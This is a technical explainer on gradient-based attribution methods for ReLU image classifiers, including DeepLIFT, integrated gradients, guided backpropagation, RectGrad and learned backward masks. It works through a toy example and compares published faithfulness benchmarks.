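| Unit | Activation at (2, 1) | Activation at (2, 3) | Actual effect on the output | Effect predicted by the gradient |
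|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 5 | +4 | +4 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | +5 | 0 |
| h4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +12 | +10 |

At x2 = 2, h2 switches off and h3 switches on. The gradient prediction extends h2's fall to −1, which overstates h2's effect by 3, and omits h3, which adds 5. These errors partly cancel, so the prediction is only 2 too low even though it omits the unit with the largest effect.

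Ablation does not reveal h3 either, because h3 is already zero at (2, 1) and setting it to zero changes nothing. It might still matter there, since its pre-activation is only 1 below the threshold and its sensitivity is 5. Methods with soft gates use this information by letting inactive units pass some signal.

### DeepLIFT and the reference input

DeepLIFT explains how a network's output differs from its output on a reference input that the user chooses. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it in 2016 with the example of a small network whose output is 0.1 at x1 = x2 = −1. Both input gradients are zero there because the only hidden unit is inactive. On the reference input (0, 0), that unit has an activation of 2 and the output is 0.5.

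A network with the hidden unit y = ReLU(x1 + 2x2 + 2) and the output 0.1 + 0.2y fits these numbers. DeepLIFT explains its output as follows:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record how much each value differs. The pre-activation goes from 2 to −1, a change of −3. The activation goes from 2 to 0, a change of −2. The output changes by −0.4.
2. Give each step a multiplier. For a weighted sum, this is the weight. For a ReLU, it is the change in the activation divided by the change in the pre-activation, here −2 / −3 = 2/3. The gradient would use the gate, which is 0.
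3. Multiply along each path to the output, and add up the paths if there are several. This gives 1 × 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.133 for x1 and 2 × 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.267 for x2.
4. Multiply by the change in each input, which is −1 for both.

The scores are −0.133 and −0.267, or one third and two thirds of the −0.4 change in the output. The scores always sum to the change in the output. Only the multiplier for the ReLU is new. It is the average slope between the reference and the input instead of the slope at the input, so it can be positive for a unit that is now inactive if the unit was active on the reference.

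The scores therefore depend heavily on the reference. Here are the scores for the same input, (−1, −1), with four different references.

| Reference | Output on the reference | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.133 | −0.267 |
| (1, −1) | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The score of x1 can be negative, positive or zero, and all three are correct because each row covers a different change. In the last row, the unit is inactive on both inputs, so there is no change to explain.

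The running example behaves in the same way. With a reference of (0, 0), every reference activation is zero, so DeepLIFT gives h1, h2 and h3 their contribution scores of 6, −3 and 0. With a reference of (2, 3), the reference output is 15, and the scores of −4, −3 and −5 add up to the difference between the actual output of 3 and 15. The inactive unit h3 has the largest of these scores in absolute value.

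*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the 2017 paper on a revised DeepLIFT, advises users to choose a reference input by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, it uses an all-zero image, because the background is all zeros. For DNA sequences, it uses either the typical frequency of each letter or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence. It also notes that multiplying the input by the gradient implicitly uses a reference of zero, so that method involves a choice of reference too.

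### Saturation and redundant causes

An output is saturated when it no longer responds to an input that helped bring it to its current level. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper illustrates this with a network that takes two inputs, computes h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), and outputs 1 − h. At i1 = i2 = 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep h at 0, but setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. With a reference of zero for both inputs, DeepLIFT gives each a score of 0.5.

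Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such causes are common in neural networks and that methods that change one component at a time systematically miss them. Engineers can often remove much of a trained network with little loss in performance, which is one piece of evidence that such causes are common. The paper also discusses preemption, where a backup cause has an effect only if the main cause is missing. In the running example, h4 is a backup for h1, so removing h1 lowers the output by less than h1's contribution score.

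### Pooling losers and ties

A unit that loses in max pooling is still on, so the argument for ignoring inactive units does not strictly apply to it, but its gradient is also zero. This is most misleading when two units have nearly equal activations. At the input (2, 0.01), h1 is 2.01 and h4 is 2. The contribution scores are 4.02 for h1 and 0 for h4, although removing h1 would lower the output by only 0.02. If x2 drops to −0.01, h4 becomes the larger of the two, and the scores change to 0 for h1 and 4 for h4.

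At x2 = 0 the two units tie, and the gradient depends on how the software breaks the tie. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, reports that standard libraries choose the first of the tied units in the window. In the running example, the input gradient at (2, 0) is (−1, 5) if h1 receives the signal, (−1, 3) if h4 receives it, and (−1, 4) if they split it equally.

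Exact ties occur in practice in image regions where all the pixels are the same, such as the background of a handwritten digit. Sharing the signal between tied units removes the arbitrary choice between them, but it does not help with near-ties. At x2 = 0.01, for example, h1 still gets the whole signal.

The Shapley value, from game theory, handles near-ties better. It adds the units one at a time, starting from zero, and averages each unit's effect over all possible orders. In the window with 2.01 and 2, h1 adds 2.01 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, for an average of 1.01. The average for h4 is 1. Multiplying these averages by the output weight of 2 gives scores of 2.02 and 2, which change without a jump at the tie.

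Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, discuss the same choice for the minimum of two inputs. With a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while the Shapley value assigns half to each. They call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other. But setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so a map that assigns nothing to the larger input hides the output's dependence on it.

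This can matter in trained networks too. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper trained a network on simulated DNA sequences, and one task was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Integrated gradients, input times gradient and the basic DeepLIFT rule sometimes missed one of the patterns. A second rule, RevealCancel, corrected this. It treats positive and negative changes separately to roughly approximate the Shapley value. Exact Shapley values are impractical for images because the number of possible feature orderings grows factorially with the number of features.

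### What integrated gradients recovers

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the input, so it includes the slopes on both sides of any gate that opens or closes along the way. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, but on the path from a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

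In the running example, only x2 changes along the path from a baseline of (2, 3). The slope of the output with respect to x2 is 7 as x2 falls from 3 to 2, and 5 as it falls from 2 to 1. The score of x2 is therefore −7 − 5 = −12, which equals the change in the output from 15 to 3. Conductance, the version of this method for hidden units, assigns −5 of the −12 to h3.

DeepLIFT approximates this calculation and requires less computation. According to *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), it replaces the gradient of each activation function with its average gradient, then applies the chain rule once. The chain rule does not hold for average gradients in general, so two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious flaw.

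The pooling window in the running example shows the problem. On the reference (1, −1), h1 is 0 and h4 is 1, so h4 is the largest and the pooled value is 1. On the input (2, 1), h1 is the largest and the pooled value is 3. The increase of 2 can be divided in several ways.

| Method | Score of h1 | Score of h4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 DeepLIFT rule for the maximum | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ordinary max-pooling gradient times the change in activation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
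| DeepLIFT, with the maximum written as h4 + ReLU(h1 − h4) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Conductance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

The second row uses the ordinary gradient, as did the public DeepLIFT code in 2017, according to Ancona and colleagues. In this example, the scores in that row do not sum to the change. Conductance assigns part of the change to h4 because h4 has the largest value for the first half of the path.

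### What integrated gradients still misses

Integrated gradients only reflects gates and switches that change along its path. As with conductance, none change on a straight line from zero if the network has no biases, so the result is the input times the gradient. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to save computation. Removing the biases from image classifiers lowered their accuracy only slightly and made it unnecessary to average gradients along the path. But in such networks, integrated gradients from zero gives no more information about inactive units than the input times the gradient does. In the running example, the path never reaches the region where h3 is on.

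A unit that is never the maximum in its pooling window along the path also gets a score of zero. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) gives the example of max(x1, x2 − 1) at the input (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x1 is always the larger entry, so x2 gets a score of zero. Their method instead builds a curved path by repeatedly changing the input so that the network's internal representation moves towards that of a reference. The path ends at (0, 1), and x2 gets a non-zero score. Changing the endpoint alone would not give x2 a non-zero score, because x1 is also the larger entry all along the straight line from (0, 1) to (3, 3).

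On ImageNet photographs, Zhuo and Ge compared several choices of path and baseline with deletion and insertion tests.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.209 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.205 | 0.476 |
| Integrated gradients from sampled images | 0.116 | 0.557 |
| IG2 | 0.115 | 0.656 |

Integrating from a black image was hardly better than taking the gradient at the input. Changing the baseline accounted for almost all the improvement in deletion and about half the improvement in insertion. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper similarly found that integrated gradients did about as well as multiplying the input by the gradient on handwritten digits, and suggested that saturation was uncommon there.

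Noise from the saturated part of the path may be one reason for the small gain. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path at the point where the output had made 90 percent of its total change. For the image classifier Inception-v3, the output reached that point on average 28 percent of the way along. The scores from the rest of the path summed to 10 percent of the change, but positive and negative scores cancelled in that sum. Their overall size was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the first part. Using the first part alone gave more faithful maps in a test that removed pixels (0.284 against 0.249 for the full path). Two other classifiers showed the same pattern.

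### Features that are absent from the image

An inactive unit can also support a prediction because the feature it detects is missing. Suppose a unit that detects spaniel snouts has a negative weight to the class "Irish setter". In a photograph of a setter, the unit is off and its contribution score is zero, but turning it on would lower the score for "Irish setter".

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, looked for such effects in image classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. With patches chosen for activating the channel least, it fell to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the three values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The random patches served as a control and showed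 that pasting in a patch has little effect by itself.

An attribution map of the original image cannot show features that matter because they are absent, since the image has no pixels to assign them to. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. For the "no green pixel" output, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels. To reveal the absent feature, they explain the same output on images of other classes. In an image with a green pixel, that pixel gets a negative score, which shows that it counts against the output.

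They also showed that ignoring absent features can cause practical problems. They trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it. A common correction penalises the network during training if its "benign" output relies on the patch. The corrected network still classified only 17 percent of malignant lesions correctly when they had a patch, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When the penalty also covered the "malignant" output, this rose to 43 percent. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 percent, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

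### Should a local explanation describe only what ran?

Defenders of gradient maps can reply that a local explanation should describe only the computation that took place. On this view, h3 is irrelevant at (2, 1), and an explanation that includes it describes the network's computation at a different input. This view fits the property that Srinivas and Fleuret call weak dependence, which means that the map depends only on the local affine function. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT lack this property, and their scores also depend on a baseline that is not part of the network. Srinivas and Fleuret assign attribution to the biases partly to avoid choosing a baseline.

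This reply is reasonable if the goal is to describe how the network arrived at 3, which the formula −x1 + 5x2 does completely. But the computation also included checking that the pre-activation of h3 was negative and that h1 was larger than h4, and these comparisons determined which formula applied. A full description would be "−x1 + 5x2, because x1 > x2 > 0", whereas the gradient gives the formula without the condition.

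*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the reply limited support by proving that gradients are informative about piecewise linear functions if we know in advance where each piece begins and ends. But in a trained network, these boundaries depend on the weights, and someone looking at a heatmap does not know them. That person could easily use the gradient at (2, 1) to predict an output of 13 at (2, 3).

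Common tests of faithfulness, such as deletion and insertion, also measure what the network does on inputs other than the original. They change many pixels at once, which usually flips gates and switches, so a map that perfectly describes the affine function at the original input can score badly.

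## Masking the backward signal by sign or by threshold

A backward mask blocks the backward signal at chosen units and leaves the prediction unchanged. The plain gradient already includes such a mask, because a closed gate blocks the signal at every inactive unit. Several methods change or extend this mask to get cleaner maps, and the simplest use only signs.

Let z and a be a unit's pre-activation and activation, and let R be the backward signal that reaches the activation from the layers above. Each masking method passes M × R to the pre-activation, where M is 0 or 1. Weighted sums and max-pooling work as in the ordinary backward pass. Below the first masked layer, R includes the effect of the masks above it, so it usually differs from the true gradient.

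### Three rules for one ReLU

| Method | M = 1 if | Map at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | (−1, 5) |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | (−3, 7) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | (2, 2) |

In the running example, h4 gets no signal under any of the rules because max-pooling does not select it. The rules treat the other units as follows.

| Unit | Pre-activation | Signal arriving | Passed by the gradient | Passed by the deconvolutional network | Passed by guided backpropagation |
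|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| h4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient removes h3 because its gate is closed. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, removes h2 because its signal is negative, but keeps h3 even though h3 outputs zero, so x1 gets 2 − 5 = −3 and x2 gets 2 + 5 = 7. Guided backpropagation removes both h2 and h3, leaving only h1. Since h1 = x1 + x2 on this input, x1 and x2 each get its signal of 2.

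Multiplying each map by the input shows which contributions each rule includes. For the gradient, the products are −2 and 5, which sum to the output of 3. For guided backpropagation, they are 4 and 2, which sum to 6, the contribution score of h1 and the only positive score in the layer. For the deconvnet, they are −6 and 7, which sum to 1. This total combines 6 from h1 with −5 from h3, whose ReLU sets its pre-activation of −1 to zero.

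The deconvnet's map happens to match the gradient at (2, 3), where h2 is off and h3 is on, but it need not match the gradient at any input. For example, if the output weight of h2 were 3 instead of −3, the deconvnet would keep both h2 and h3, although the two are never on for the same input.

### Why the sign rules block negative signals

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used the deconvnet to find which pattern in an image activated a particular unit. They keep that unit's activation, set the rest of its layer to zero, and run the network in reverse. At each layer they put values back where the pooling switches recorded the maxima, apply a ReLU, and apply the layer's filters in transposed form. They apply the ReLU because activations are never negative, so their reconstruction should not be either.

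That reason applies to reconstructing activations but not to gradients, which can be negative. Zeiler and Fergus also tried using the gates from the forward pass, as the gradient does, and found the pictures significantly less clear. To check the visualisations against the network, they covered the part of an image that appeared in a visualisation, and activity in the corresponding channel dropped sharply.

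The deconvnet's ReLU rule uses only the backward signal, so the image can influence the result only through the max-pooling switches and the size of the starting activation. In a network without max-pooling, every image would give the same picture of a unit, up to scale. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) encountered this problem in *Striving for Simplicity* with an image classifier that had no pooling layers. The deconvnet produced usable pictures of the classifier's lowest layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones.

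In "Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net", Springenberg et al. proposed guided backpropagation, which restores the forward gates and keeps the deconvnet's sign rule. The gates bring back information about the image. The sign rule removes negative signals, which they explain belong to units that lower the activation they want to visualise. For a fair comparison, they inserted max-pooling into the trained network so that the deconvnet had switches to use, and also tried a network trained with max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures in both cases, but they judged this by eye and did not test whether the cleaner pictures were more faithful.

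Both methods began as ways to visualize what activates a single unit. Researchers later used them to explain class scores, which also requires accounting for the units that lower the score.

### The hypothesis that irrelevant units make maps noisy

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim and colleagues ask what a mask should remove. They list three earlier explanations for noise in gradient maps: the scattered pixels might matter to the network, the gradient might change abruptly because the function is piecewise linear, or important features might have small gradients because the output has saturated. They propose a fourth explanation. A pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if at least one unit in every layer above it is on. If irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs along with relevant ones, the gradient will be non-zero at irrelevant pixels too.

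Their first experiment tests whether gradient maps can highlight pixels that carry no information about the class. They replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random pixel values and trained a small convolutional network on these images. Test accuracy was 73.1 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for the same network trained on ordinary images. The gradient maps were still consistently non-zero in the patch.

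Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task, which is a good reason to want a different map. They conclude that the maps can be untruthful, but the experiment doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about the network. A non-zero gradient at the patch means that changing the patch would change the class score. When they later used the experiment to compare methods, the patch was identical in every image, so nothing in training pushed the network to ignore changes to it.

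The second experiment compares units over the object with units over the background. Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class, and marked the object in each. They then set activations in the intermediate layers to zero in random order, either only over the object or only over the background. After each step they measured the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class, and averaged the results over 50 random orders. Removing object activations reduced the margin more than removing background activations.

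The hypothesis also requires that background features pass through the ReLUs about as often as object features. Kim and colleagues looked at activations from sample images and saw no great difference in how often the network kept each kind, but they left measuring these rates to future work. They also point to reports that adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them, have much cleaner gradient maps, and suggest that ordinary training retains features regardless of relevance.

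The evidence supports part of the hypothesis. Background units matter less than object units in this network, and many background units are on. But neither experiment shows that these units cause most of the noise, and neither rules out the three other explanations.

Kim and colleagues averaged the backward signal over channels at several depths in Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, and found that background noise increased towards the input. They attribute this to repeated multiplication, which turns small gradients at irrelevant units into large ones. But the same multiplication acts on the signal from relevant units, so it cannot by itself explain why noise would grow faster than that signal. A mask in each layer might still separate the two better than a threshold on the finished map, which cannot do so if noise from many units has already mixed with the useful signal.

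### How RectGrad works

RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, masks units by their contribution scores at every ReLU layer. To compute a map:

1. Run the network on the image and store every activation.
2. Start the backward pass from the class score. At each ReLU layer, multiply each unit's activation a by the signal R that has reached it.
3. Find the q-th percentile of these products in the layer and call it τ.
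4. Pass R on unchanged at units where a × R > τ, and block it elsewhere.
5. Continue down to the input, multiply the signal there by the pixel values, and set negative results to zero.

A percentile threshold adapts to each layer. A single fixed threshold could block every unit in some layer and leave the map blank. The products in step 2 are true contribution scores only in the highest masked layer. The toy function with four activations was meant to justify ranking units by the signed product rather than its absolute value.

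In the running example, the products are 6, −3, 0 and 0. Their median is 0, so only h1 passes a threshold at the 50th percentile. The signal at the input is then (2, 2), and the final scores are 4 and 2.

This is the same result as guided backpropagation times the input, and Kim and colleagues prove that the two always agree when τ = 0. An activation a after a ReLU is never negative, so a × R > 0 exactly when a and R are both positive. Since a is positive exactly when z is, this condition is the same as z > 0 and R > 0, which is the guided rule. The two methods therefore pass the same signal at every layer, and they produce the same final map if one also multiplies the guided signal by the input and sets negative results to zero.

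A similar argument applies to the deconvnet. Adding a tiny positive number ε to every activation makes all of them positive, so (a + ε) × R is positive exactly when R is. The mask then depends only on the sign of the signal R, and the gate has no effect.

### Why most thresholds give the same map

RectGrad has one setting, the percentile q. On ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues found the maps incomprehensible at q = 0 and much better by q = 20. The maps hardly changed between q = 20 and q = 80, and then grew sparser.

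Kim and colleagues suggest that the plateau comes from inactive units, whose products are all zero. Suppose 20 percent of the products in a layer are negative, 60 percent are zero and 20 percent are positive. Every percentile between the 20th and the 80th is then zero, so τ = 0 and the method is guided backpropagation times the input. These figures are plausible, since Szymanski and colleagues counted 48 percent of VGG16's units as inactive, including those that max pooling did not select. If the signal is negative at half of the remaining units, the plateau would run from about the 26th to the 74th percentile. It would be wider in lower layers, because units also have products of zero when a mask in a higher layer has cut off their signal.

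The formula also explains why the maps are so poor at q = 0, which Kim and colleagues do not discuss. The threshold is then the lowest product in the layer, which is normally negative. An inactive unit's product is zero, which is above a negative threshold, so every inactive unit passes its signal on, whatever the signal's sign. In the running example, τ = −3 blocks h2 but lets the 5 at h3 through its closed gate, which gives (−3, 7), the same result as the deconvnet. In a large network, a low percentile blocks a few units with strongly negative products and opens every closed gate.

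RectGrad therefore differs from guided backpropagation only when its percentile is above the plateau. In one photograph of a butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept the flowers and grass around it, while those above the 95th kept mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for their visual comparisons, which passes about 2 percent of the units in each layer. A unit just below the threshold loses its whole signal.

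Convolutional layers can distort this ranking at the edge of an image. They usually pad their input with zeros, which sometimes produces unusually high activations along the border. These activations raise the products there, so the signal goes to the border instead of the object. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues block the signal along the border before it passes back through each such layer. They also offer an optional, smoother rule for max-pooling.

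The final multiplication by the input introduces its own bias. A pixel with the value zero scores zero however strong its signal. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) shows this with pictures of people in dark sunglasses. RectGrad's maps for "eyeglasses" left out the glasses, although they were the crucial feature, and the paper proposes a variant designed to remove this bias. Which pixels score zero because of their value depends on how the images are scaled. Kim and colleagues scaled CIFAR-10 images from −1 to 1, so mid-grey always scores zero. A dark pixel then has a negative value, so it gets a nonzero score only if its signal is also negative.

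### What retraining showed

Kim and colleagues tested RectGrad with remove-and-retrain, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels, and keep-and-retrain, which replaces the lowest-scoring ones. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for the first test and the area above it for the second, so lower is better in both columns.

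| Method | Remove and retrain | Keep and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad did best in both tests. The plain gradient did no better than removing pixels at random, so it is a weak baseline. In remove-and-retrain, RectGrad leads the gradient by 0.0183, but multiplying the gradient by the input gains 0.0160 without any masking. The remaining 0.0023 is small for an average over three networks at each of five removal levels. The keep-and-retrain result is more convincing, because multiplying by the input accounts for only about a quarter of RectGrad's lead over the gradient, and the nearest competitor, DeepLIFT, is 0.0546 behind. By this measure,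 RectGrad is better at identifying pixels the classifier can do without than the ones it needs most.

These results come from a network with four convolutional layers that reached 74.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was low even in 2019. Kim and colleagues also thresholded the other methods' maps to make them about as sparse as RectGrad's. This may have affected the comparison, because the tests remove up to 90 percent of the image, and a threshold that sets most scores to zero leaves those pixels unranked.

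Kim and colleagues also found that, on the images with the random patch, RectGrad and DeepLIFT gave the patch little of their total score, while the other methods gave it a noticeable share. On ordinary images, RectGrad put less of its score on the background than the other methods, and its maps varied less from pixel to pixel. These are good results if the aim is to point at the object. However, a network can also rely on the background, and a method that always suppressed the background would do well on the same measures.

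### What is lost with the negative signals

Guided backpropagation and RectGrad with a threshold of zero or more block every negative signal. This can remove evidence in favour of the class as well as evidence against it. In the running example, blocking h2 removes a negative effect of x1, since raising x1 raises h2 and so lowers the output. It also removes a positive effect of x2, since raising x2 lowers h2 and so raises the output. This positive effect contributes 3 of the 5 that the gradient gives x2.

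*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes this in general terms by recasting the backward pass as a game between two players, in which the turn passes to the opponent at each negative weight. It proves that the gradient at an input is the difference between two nonnegative quantities, one for paths with a positive effect and one for paths with a negative effect. In the running example, these quantities are 2 and 3 for x1, and 5 and 0 for x2. A rule that kept only the positive paths would give (2, 5). Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2) because it blocks the signal as soon as it turns negative, before a second negative weight can make it positive again.

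Cancellation of this kind is easy to imagine in practice. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of test cases for attribution methods, describes a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature usually lowers the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. A network could compute this as 5 − 2 × ReLU(n − d), where n is 1 for a normal temperature and d is the strength of the drug's effect. At n = 1 and d = 0.5, the predicted risk is 4, and the gradient is −2 for the temperature and 2 for the drug. The signal at the only hidden unit is −2, so guided backpropagation blocks it and gives both inputs zero. The map then shows neither the temperature, which lowers the predicted risk, nor the drug, which raises it.

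### Learning masks for both signs

Disentangled masked backpropagation keeps negative contributions and tries to discard nuisance factors that have no effect on the output. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, argue that gradient maps are noisy because they mix these factors with pixels that count for the class and pixels that count against it. They learn a mask for each image instead of fixing a rule in advance.

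Every hidden unit gets a number σ between 0 and 1. The method then runs two backward passes through the network's ordinary gates. One multiplies the signal at each unit by σ, and the other multiplies it by 1 − σ. Multiplying each resulting signal by the input, and adding the corresponding terms for the biases, gives two partial outputs, y⁺ and y⁻. The rest of the true output y is the nuisance term, yⁿ = y − y⁺ − y⁻. The numbers σ are chosen to minimise

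y⁻ − y⁺ + |yⁿ|,

which makes y⁺ as large as possible, y⁻ as small as possible, and the nuisance term close to zero. The final map adds the two signals, each multiplied by the input. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent, or about 20 seconds per image on the graphics card that Ruiz and colleagues used.

With one hidden layer, this does not change the final map. In the running example, the best choice is σ = 1 for h1 and σ = 0 for h2, which gives y⁺ = 6 and y⁻ = −3. Since σ and 1 − σ sum to 1, the two signals sum to the plain gradient, and the final scores are still −2 and 5.

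The nuisance term appears only with two or more layers. Suppose every σ is 0 or 1, so each unit is either "positive" or "negative". The first pass follows only paths whose units are all positive, and the second only paths whose units are all negative. A path through a positive unit in one layer and a negative unit in another is in neither pass, so it is part of the nuisance term. VGG16 has 15 ReLU layers. If all of them are masked, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of positive and negative units, and the final map includes two of them.

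It is less clear whether the discarded paths are a nuisance. The objective only requires their total to be close to zero, which can happen when large positive and negative effects cancel. A pixel could therefore have a strong effect through the discarded paths and still be missing from the map. The objective also rewards any choice of σ that makes y⁺ and y⁻ more extreme, so the split partly reflects how the objective was defined.

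### How the learned masks performed

Ruiz and colleagues tested the maps with insertion, which adds the highest-scoring pixels first. To test negative scores, they devised complementary insertion, which adds the lowest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probabilities of the other classes present. It uses photographs from the VOC dataset that contain several kinds of object. If a map for "dog" gives negative scores to a cat in the same picture, the probability of "cat" should rise quickly. A higher result is better in both tests.

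They first compared versions of the method with parts of the objective left out.

| Objective | VGG16, insertion | VGG16, complementary | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient × input) | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Positive term only | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Positive and negative terms | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| All three terms | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

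On VGG16, the version that used only positive evidence had the best insertion score in the table but the worst complementary score, lower even than that of the unmasked map. Testing with ordinary insertion alone would have favored this version. Adding the negative term tripled the complementary score for VGG16 and raised it by about half for ResNet-50. The nuisance term improved the insertion score on both networks but did not improve the complementary score on either.

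In the main comparison, Ruiz and colleagues multiplied the gradient and guided backpropagation by the input, as they did with their own signals.

| Data and network | Test | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16 | Insertion | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| VOC, VGG16 | Complementary | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
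| VOC, ResNet-50 | Complementary | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | Insertion | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Insertion | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Average | | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The learned masks had the best average of the 12 methods tested. Their advantage over Grad-CAM was large on VOC insertion but only 0.01 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM was clearly better for VGG16 on ImageNet. Grad-CAM needs only one backward pass but produces a coarse map, so the main benefit of the extra 20 seconds spent learning a mask is finer detail.

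Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient in three of the four insertion tests and worse in both complementary tests, as one would expect from a rule that blocks negative signals. But complementary insertion covers only one kind of negative evidence, pixels that belong to another labelled object. It would miss a patch of background that lowers the score for "dog" without raising the score for "cat".

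Ruiz and colleagues also ran the weight randomisation test on the last layer. The rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.99 for guided backpropagation on every network and dataset, and between −0.03 and 0.02 for the learned masks. The high correlation is damaging for guided backpropagation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that maps that barely depend on a model's parameters cannot by themselves support strong claims about that model's reasoning. The low correlation is weaker evidence for the learned masks, since a map of pure noise would also have a correlation near zero.

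### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Dropping negative signals has also been tested on newer networks, with results that depend on the test. *DEX-AR* (2026) explains the output of vision-language models, which generate text about images. It uses gradients with respect to attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of the input influences another. Setting negative gradients to zero improved the overlap between the highlighted and target regions from 24.54 to 33.05 on LLaVA, but improved it by only 2 points on Florence-2 and 0.65 on PaliGemma. This overlap measures how well a map locates an object, which need not match what the model's output depends on.

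*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) keeps both positive and negative values in its maps for vision transformers, image classifiers built from attention layers. Its test removes 196 image patches one at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and takes the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, the two-signed method scored 0.3824, against 0.3691 for the next best method. The whole gain came from removing the least important patches first, and the method did slightly worse when the most important went first. On VOC images with two classes, it scored 0.4626 against 0.4270, a larger lead that came mostly from removing the most important patches first. The methods differ in more than their treatment of signs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of keeping negative values.

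For ReLU networks, *DeepFaith* (2025) compares guided backpropagation with the gradient more broadly. It ranks 15 attribution methods, including its own, on ten measures of faithfulness and reports each method's average rank. Only one of its three image classifiers, ResNet-50, uses ReLUs.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 10.4 | 7.6 |
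| Grad-CAM | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| LRP | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Lower ranks are better. The guided mask made almost no difference on ordinary photographs but a large difference on retina scans, and it ranked well behind integrated gradients and LRP on both. An average rank does not show how far apart two methods are, and it depends on which methods are compared. This comparison did not include RectGrad or disentangled masked backpropagation.

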